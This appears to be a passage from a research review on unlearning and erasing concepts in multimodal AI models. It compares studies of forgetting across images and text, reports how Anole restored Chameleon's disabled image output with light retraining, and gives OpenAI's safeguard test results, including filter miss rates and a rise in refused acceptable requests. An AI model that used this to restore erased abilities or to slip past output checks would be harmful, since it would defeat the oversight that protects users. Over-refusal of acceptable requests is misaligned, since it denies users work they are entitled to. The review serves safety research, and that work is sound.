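Unlearning with photographs carried over fairly well to text questions, producing about 63 per cent of the drop that direct training on text produced. Text-only unlearning produced only 31 per cent of the possible drop on photographs. The same imbalance appeared with all four methods, whether the researchers changed all the weights or only adapters.

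Even the small effect of text-only training on photograph questions may not be targeted forgetting. With NPO, accuracy on these questions fell by 11.6 points for the subjects the model was supposed to forget and by 11.9 points for related subjects it was supposed to keep. In four of the eight combinations of method and training type, accuracy fell at least as much for the subjects to keep as for those to forget.

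Forgetting was also incomplete when the model was questioned about photographs, the type of input used for unlearning. After NPO with photographs, the model correctly answered 45.2 per cent of the original photograph questions and 53.8 per cent of the reworded versions. Its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts fell from 66.9 per cent before unlearning to 50.7 per cent.

Scores on general tests barely changed despite these losses. When Liu and colleagues applied NPO with photographs through adapters, accuracy on photograph questions about the forgotten subjects fell from 82.6 to 58.4 per cent, while the POPE score fell only from 88.4 to 88.0. This is direct evidence that the POPE score can stay steady when a model loses specific knowledge, which was the concern about Janus-Pro's result after Obliviate.

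### Why the two studies disagree

Balaji and colleagues found that forgetting spread better from text to images, while Liu and colleagues found that it spread better from images to text. The most likely reason is that the studies used different kinds of images. In the first study's test, the image was a picture of a written request, so a model that could read it received much the same words as in training. A photograph of Taylor Swift contains no such words, so the model has to recognise her first, and text-only unlearning never trained it on that step.

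The studies also removed different things. A refusal is one general response that can apply to many requests, while a birthplace is a separate fact about each person. This difference probably matters less than the images, because Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reply "I don't know" to text questions, and it still answered 72.6 per cent of the photograph questions correctly.

Differences in the text questions may explain the weaker transfer from images to text in the first study. Liu and colleagues asked for the same fact in both versions, whereas Balaji and colleagues wrote new questions in six styles. Some of these were fairly innocent, such as what materials controlled demolitions in mining require, and a model that answers them has not necessarily failed to unlearn.

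Neither team tried the other's images, so these explanations remain untested. The study with photographs is more relevant to unified models, because recognising the logo on a can also involves starting from a photograph.

### Forgetting a face but keeping the facts

*MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, ACL 2025) is the closest tested case of deliberately removing knowledge from one route. After unlearning, the model should fail questions that identify a person by photograph but still answer questions that give the person's name.

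The method compares how much each weight matters to the knowledge being removed and to the knowledge being kept. Let $L_T$ be the loss on photograph questions about the target person. Let $L_P$ be the loss on the knowledge to preserve, which includes text questions about the same person and questions about other people. The forgetting step may change weight $\theta_i$ only if

$$\left(\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 \ge \beta \left(\frac{\partial L_P}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

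Huo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. A weight with gradients of 0.3 for the target and 0.1 for the preserved knowledge passes, because the squared gradient for the target (0.09) is larger than the other (0.01), while a weight with gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 fails. The forgetting step then raises the loss on the target's photographs by changing only the weights that passed, while ordinary training on other people's photographs limits the damage.

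They tested the method on fictional people from MLLMU-Bench, introduced in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024). Each person has a portrait, seven multiple-choice questions about it and seven more in text alone. They first taught LLaVA-1.5 the profiles, then made it forget some of them. The table also includes a later method, from *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), that changes only the vision encoder and the part that connects it to the language model.

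| Method | Forgotten people, with portrait (lower is better) | Forgotten people, by name | Other people, with portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 38.4% | 45.2% |
| Forgetting and retention training, no mask | 40.0% | 33.6% | 44.3% |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% |
| Vision parts only | 29.6% | 38.4% | 45.0% |

MMUnlearner lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on the portraits and 4.2 on the text questions, so the removal was clearly selective. It was even more selective on Qwen2-VL, where accuracy fell by 11.2 and 0.6 points. On that model, Huo and colleagues reported no loss on other people's portraits, but Wang and colleagues later reported a fall from 56.0 to 47.4 per cent for the same method.

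These scores have other weaknesses. LLaVA-1.5 answered fewer than half of the questions correctly before unlearning, so it had little knowledge to lose. When Huo and colleagues changed only its vision encoder, accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people also fell, from 38.4 to 33.0 per cent, even though a text question should not use the vision encoder. Differences of about five points on these questions may therefore have little to do with what the model knows.

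Wang and colleagues avoid damage to text answers by leaving the whole language model unchanged. Their training pushes the vectors for a target's portrait away from their original values and towards the average for people the model should still recognise. To protect those people, it adds a product of two small matrices, $BA$, to each layer's weights $W$:

$$(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx$$

The researchers build $A$ from directions that the retained images rarely use, then train only $B$. For a retained image, $Ax$ is close to zero, so the layer's output barely changes. Even so, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on photographs of real people fell from 48.0 to 36.1 per cent in one benchmark.

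This is good evidence that separate weights can protect one route while an edit weakens another. However, both methods remove recognition from photographs, the ability that generation-only erasure must keep. The facts also remain in the language model, so anyone who knows the person's name can still ask for them.

Unlearning can also weaken a model's ability to answer questions about other things in the same picture. For *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 fictional profiles and asked about both private facts and visible details, such as the person's appearance, for each portrait. Training a model to refuse the private questions also weakened its answers about visible details. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same problem with refusal training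 on this benchmark. Tests of a unified model after erasure could likewise include questions about the colour and shape of a Coca-Cola can as well as its brand.

### Forgetting on both routes at once

Other researchers want a fact to disappear however a user asks for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built the *UMU-Bench* benchmark to test this, using 500 fictional and 153 real people, with the same knowledge available through text and images. They found that existing methods often removed a fact for one type of input but not the other.

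The newest results on this benchmark come from *CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and corrects the model's internal vectors at the positions where it predicts the answer. For a vector $h$ at one of these positions, the corrected vector is

$$\bar{h} = h + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,hAB$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices, $k$ is their rank and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The same matrices are used for questions with and without a photograph. For each fact, training puts more weight on whichever route still has the larger forgetting loss. It also removes the parts of an update that conflict with retained knowledge, much like the gradient projection described earlier.

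The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 filled in a missing fact correctly after the researchers made it forget 5 per cent of the fictional people.

| Method | Forgotten people, with photo | Forgotten people, by name | Other people, with photo | Other people, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 74% | 90% | 71% |
| NPO on photo questions | 44% | 68% | 54% | 70% |
| NPO on both kinds | 40% | 32% | 45% | 40% |
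| CAUSE | 14% | 20% | 82% | 63% |

CAUSE is much more selective than NPO, which damaged the model's knowledge of other people almost as badly as its knowledge of the targets. But CAUSE's corrections are separate matrices applied while the model runs, so anyone with the weights could leave them out.

Unlearning with NPO on photo questions hardly affected LLaVA-1.5's answers to questions that named the person, whereas Liu and colleagues found stronger transfer in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model may be part of the reason, since LLaVA-1.5 also had the weakest transfer from images to text in the study by Balaji and colleagues. Researchers had also only recently taught LLaVA-1.5 its fictional people, while Qwen3-VL-8B knew its real subjects from pretraining. When researchers trained unified models on recognition or generation alone, newly taught facts tended not to transfer to the other task. Forgetting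 may therefore spread further for a famous logo than for an invented person.

Li and colleagues also checked individual facts. After CAUSE, the model could still produce about 30 of the 149 facts it was meant to forget (20.1 per cent) through at least one route, but only 6.0 per cent through both, which leaves about 21 facts available through only one route. Average scores for each route cannot reveal this, so tests of erasure should also track each concept across all its routes. Even that may miss some leaks. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) proposes testing whether separate pieces of information can together still identify somebody.

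### When the output is a picture

In all these experiments, both routes end in text, so they share a language model and the output layer that chooses its words. CAUSE depends on this because it applies the same correction at the point where any answer begins. Janus-Pro and BAGEL have no such common point for naming a logo and drawing it. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives separate formulations for unlearning in vision-language models and in diffusion models.

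Forgetting therefore probably spreads less between drawing and recognition than between two kinds of question. That would help generation-only erasure, but these experiments cannot confirm it because every answer is text. Most of the questions also ask for a fact about the person in a photograph, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model failed to recognise the person or that it failed to recall the fact.

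MMUnlearner's mask may be the easiest of these methods to adapt. For Janus-Pro, the target loss could be computed on prompts to draw the Coca-Cola logo, and the preserved loss on questions about photographs of it. However, squaring the 14-fold imbalance that Rao and Rachuri measured between Janus-Pro's generation and recognition gradients gives a ratio of nearly 200. If an erasure loss had a similar imbalance, a threshold of 1 would let the edit change almost every weight, including many that recognition depends on. An editor would have to rescale the two gradients first.

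## What released systems show

Companies have had to decide what images their unified models may generate before experiments like these were available. In June 2024, Meta published weights for a version of Chameleon that could read images but not generate them. In March 2025, OpenAI enabled image generation in GPT-4o, keeping the weights private and adding external checks.

Each of these is a case report that describes one system with nothing to compare it to. One case can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen in other systems, and it is weak evidence about causes. The companies also choose which tests to publish, so they may have used methods they don't mention.

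### Chameleon without its image output

Meta (2024) released Chameleon for research only, in two sizes with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Both accepted any mixture of text and images but replied only in text. Meta had tuned them for safety but recognised that risks remained. It wrote that it was "not releasing the Chameleon image generation model" for the time being. It did not list the risks, but hoped that researchers would use the released models to find new ways of detecting and reducing them.

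It is less clear how Meta removed the image output. The announcement reads as if the company held back a separate model. Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) suggests that Meta disabled image output in the model it released, because it allows researchers to modify the model but forbids them to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". Meta's model card (2024) is only a few lines long and doesn't resolve this. Meta did not explain in any of these documents whether it had altered the trained weights.

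In a crude sense, the release achieved generation-only erasure for every concept at once. Someone could still show the model a Coca-Cola can and ask about it, but the model would not draw the can or anything else. Recognition seems to have survived well, since outside researchers who tried the model found it strong at understanding images. Preserving recognition while erasing only one logo is much harder, because the rest of the model's drawing ability has to keep working.

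### How little it took to restore drawing

Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) restored image output to the smaller Chameleon within weeks, presenting the result in *ANOLE* in July 2024. They trained fewer than 40 million of its parameters, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, on 5,859 images. Their examples include a croissant beside a steaming cup of coffee, a Tokyo street at night and dinosaurs walking through Times Square.

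The training images, fewer than 6,000 from an art collection, are unlikely to have taught the model what all these things look like. More likely, most of this knowledge was still in the weights Meta had published. Chern and colleagues expected this, because Chameleon had learned from text and images together during its original training.

Janus-Pro is a reason for some caution, because it learned to draw common objects while its language model stayed fixed. A model can therefore learn to draw through a few new parts even if the rest of the network has never drawn anything. But Janus-Pro's developers used ImageNet for this, which has more than a million photographs, around 200 times as many as Anole needed. Anole's small number of images is therefore better evidence of leftover knowledge than its small number of trained parameters. A proper control would apply the same light training to a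 similar model that had only learned to read images, but the Anole study did not include one.

The study has other gaps. Chern and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, without FID, GenEval or any similar score. They wanted to preserve the model's understanding of images but did not measure it before and after. Still, the restored model was good enough for others to build on. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) uses Anole as the base for a model that generates pictures as part of its reasoning, and *X-Prompt* (2025) describes another image-generating model based on Chameleon.

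As with the image classifiers that seemed to have forgotten aeroplanes, the missing output was a poor guide to what the network still contained.

### Why one missing logo is a different problem

Meta had disabled the general ability to generate images, which almost any set of ordinary pictures could restore. A model with an erased logo can still draw everything else. It lacks either the logo's appearance or the link from the brand's name to that appearance, and ordinary pictures of cafés and streets might not supply either. Anole therefore shows that a disabled output can be easy to restore, but not that an erased concept would be.

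It is also unclear which sensitive concepts returned when Anole restored Chameleon's ability to generate images. Chern and colleagues warn that they had not trained Anole's image output to be safe, but they report no tests with nudity, gore or logos. If Chameleon had never learned to draw one of these, their experiment would not have revealed it.

Chameleon's case supports the earlier warning that retraining could undo an edit confined to a small part of a model near its image output, such as Janus-Pro's image head. It is weaker evidence of how long Obliviate's erasures would last, because Obliviate changes layers throughout the language model.

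Before publishing an erased model, developers could test for this by lightly retraining a copy on harmless pictures without the logo, then counting how often the logo appears in the images it generates. If the logo returned, people who fine-tuned the model for an unrelated purpose could bring it back without meaning to.

### The checks around GPT-4o

OpenAI left GPT-4o's drawing ability in place and tried to control what reached the user. In its addendum of March 2025, OpenAI describes safeguards at three stages:

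- The chat model can refuse a request, in which case it never calls the image generator.
- If it does call the generator, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can block it.
- After the model has drawn an image, other classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content rules check the result and can withhold it.

OpenAI also runs a classifier on uploaded images to find photographs of children. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it caught 97 per cent of the photographs of children, but about one in five of the images it flagged were misclassified. OpenAI tuned it to flag too many images rather than too few.

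OpenAI tested the safeguards on three sets of prompts, once with only the prompt and output checks and once with the chat model's refusals added. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted to error rates, so lower is better.

| Prompts | Rule-breaking output: checks only | Rule-breaking output: with refusals | Acceptable requests refused: checks only | Acceptable requests refused: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
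| From outside testers trying to defeat the safeguards | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, refusals by the chat model prevented about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that the system turned down. On the real-world scenarios, refusals had little effect on either measure. Surprisingly, these scenarios led to more violations than prompts written to defeat the safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It chose the scenarios to cover its various safety categories, so they may contain more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does.

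Violent, abusive and hateful images were harder to control than erotic ones. With all the safeguards on, 4.8 per cent of the outside testers' prompts in these categories still produced rule-breaking output, compared with 2.1 per cent for erotic content. The system also refused about a fifth of the acceptable requests in these categories. Gore was also harder to control than nudity in the erasure experiments. Part of the difficulty for OpenAI is that its rules generally allow violence in fiction and hateful symbols in a critical or educational setting, so a check has to judge a picture's purpose as well as its content.

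None of these figures measures how often GPT-4o would draw forbidden content without any checks, so they are little evidence of what its weights contain. The addendum does not mention removing any concept from the weights, but it does acknowledge that the model can depict many public figures from their names alone. OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-4o refers to safeguards at both the model and system levels. The model-level safeguards could include refusal training, data filtering or even erasure.

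### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is more useful here because it counts the forbidden images that the model itself produced. OpenAI also reports how many of these would have got past the checks in each mode.

| Mode | Images generated | Rule-breaking images | Caught by the checks | Missed | Missed, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
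| Standard | 3,112 | 685 | 658 | 27 | 0.87% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 406 | 58 | 0.84% |

Training the thinking mode to turn bad requests into harmless ones cut the rate of forbidden images by more than two thirds. But the checks caught only 87.5 per cent of those images, compared with 96 per cent in standard mode, so forbidden images would have reached users at almost the same rate in both modes. The prompt filter alone would have caught 48 per cent in thinking mode and 77 per cent in standard mode. The training probably dealt with the obvious requests and left the subtle ones, which filters also miss.

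In September 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. It compared both with Images 2.0, again using prompts designed to produce forbidden images.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Rule-breaking image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The differences in the last column are too small to be statistically significant. Images 2.0 also did worse here than in April, so the two tests are not directly comparable. The middle column combines requests stopped before drawing with images stopped afterwards, so readers cannot work out how often the new models drew something forbidden.

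Safety relied on blocking far more for sexual content than for violence. With Sunburst, 89.1 per cent of the sexual prompts were blocked and 10.4 per cent produced a safe image. For violence and gore, 16.3 per cent were blocked and 83.1 per cent produced a safe image.

OpenAI kept the same basic arrangement but changed some parts. A language model now checks requests before they reach the image generator, instead of the classifiers described in the April card. Another check examines an uploaded picture and the prompt together to catch malicious edits that neither would reveal alone.

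The September card also has a section on training data, which the 2025 addendum and the April card lack. OpenAI reports that it filters the data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to "prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive material, including explicit content. This filtering comes closer to erasure than any other measure in these documents, because it limits what the model learns. But OpenAI does not report testing which concepts the finished model cannot draw, or whether it still recognises them.

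Google's documents allow less comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*, from February 2026, covers a model that reads text, images, audio and video and can reply with text and images. The card describes safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For the training data and further safety details, it refers readers to the card for the underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives safety results for text answers as percentage changes from an older model, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's rates for images. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google's image editor switched to a newer model in November.

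### Why companies that host their models prefer checks

OpenAI's documents contain several practical reasons for controlling a model from outside, one of which is that an external check is easy to change. OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. With GPT-4o it allowed adult public figures, subject to its other rules, because such pictures can be useful in education, history, satire and political speech. If it had erased politicians from the weights, it would have had to teach the model their faces again.

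Checks can also apply different rules to different people, whereas erasing a concept removes it for everyone. OpenAI uses stricter rules for users it believes are under 18, although the same model may also serve adults. Checks also make new risks easier to handle. When an expert judged that a few diagrams from Images 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous substances, OpenAI wrote a new content policy and had its existing monitor enforce it.

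For a company that wants to keep recognition, the most relevant advantage of checks is that they don't change the model's weights, so they cannot make it misname a can of Coca-Cola. Their main drawback is that they wrongly refused some requests in OpenAI's tests, whereas erasure tends to damage neighbouring concepts for every user.

### Why published weights change the choice

All of these advantages depend on the company running the model itself. The figures for Images 2.0 give a rough idea of what would happen otherwise. The share of adversarial prompts that end in a forbidden image would rise from 0.87 to 22 per cent in standard mode, about 25 times as high, and from 0.84 to 6.7 per cent in thinking mode, eight times as high. The training made almost no difference to OpenAI's users, but it would matter a great deal if the weights leaked.

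Erasure is attractive for open models because it is built into the model people download. Results so far suggest it could work reasonably well for a single logo requested by name. It is a poor substitute for checks when the target is a broad category such as gore, since Janus-Pro still generated most of its gory images even after Obliviate was applied.

Chameleon shows the limits of releasing a model without a risky ability and forbidding people to restore it. A licence can deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does not change the weights. Anole restored Chameleon's image generation, and once it was public, anyone could download a model that generated images and had no safety training for them.

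A company that hosts its model can also use both erasure and checks. Erasure suits material that is unacceptable for any user or purpose, such as sexual images of children. The flexibility of a check has no value there, because no change of policy would allow such images. Moderators still need software that recognises them, so this is one of the strongest cases for generation-only erasure.
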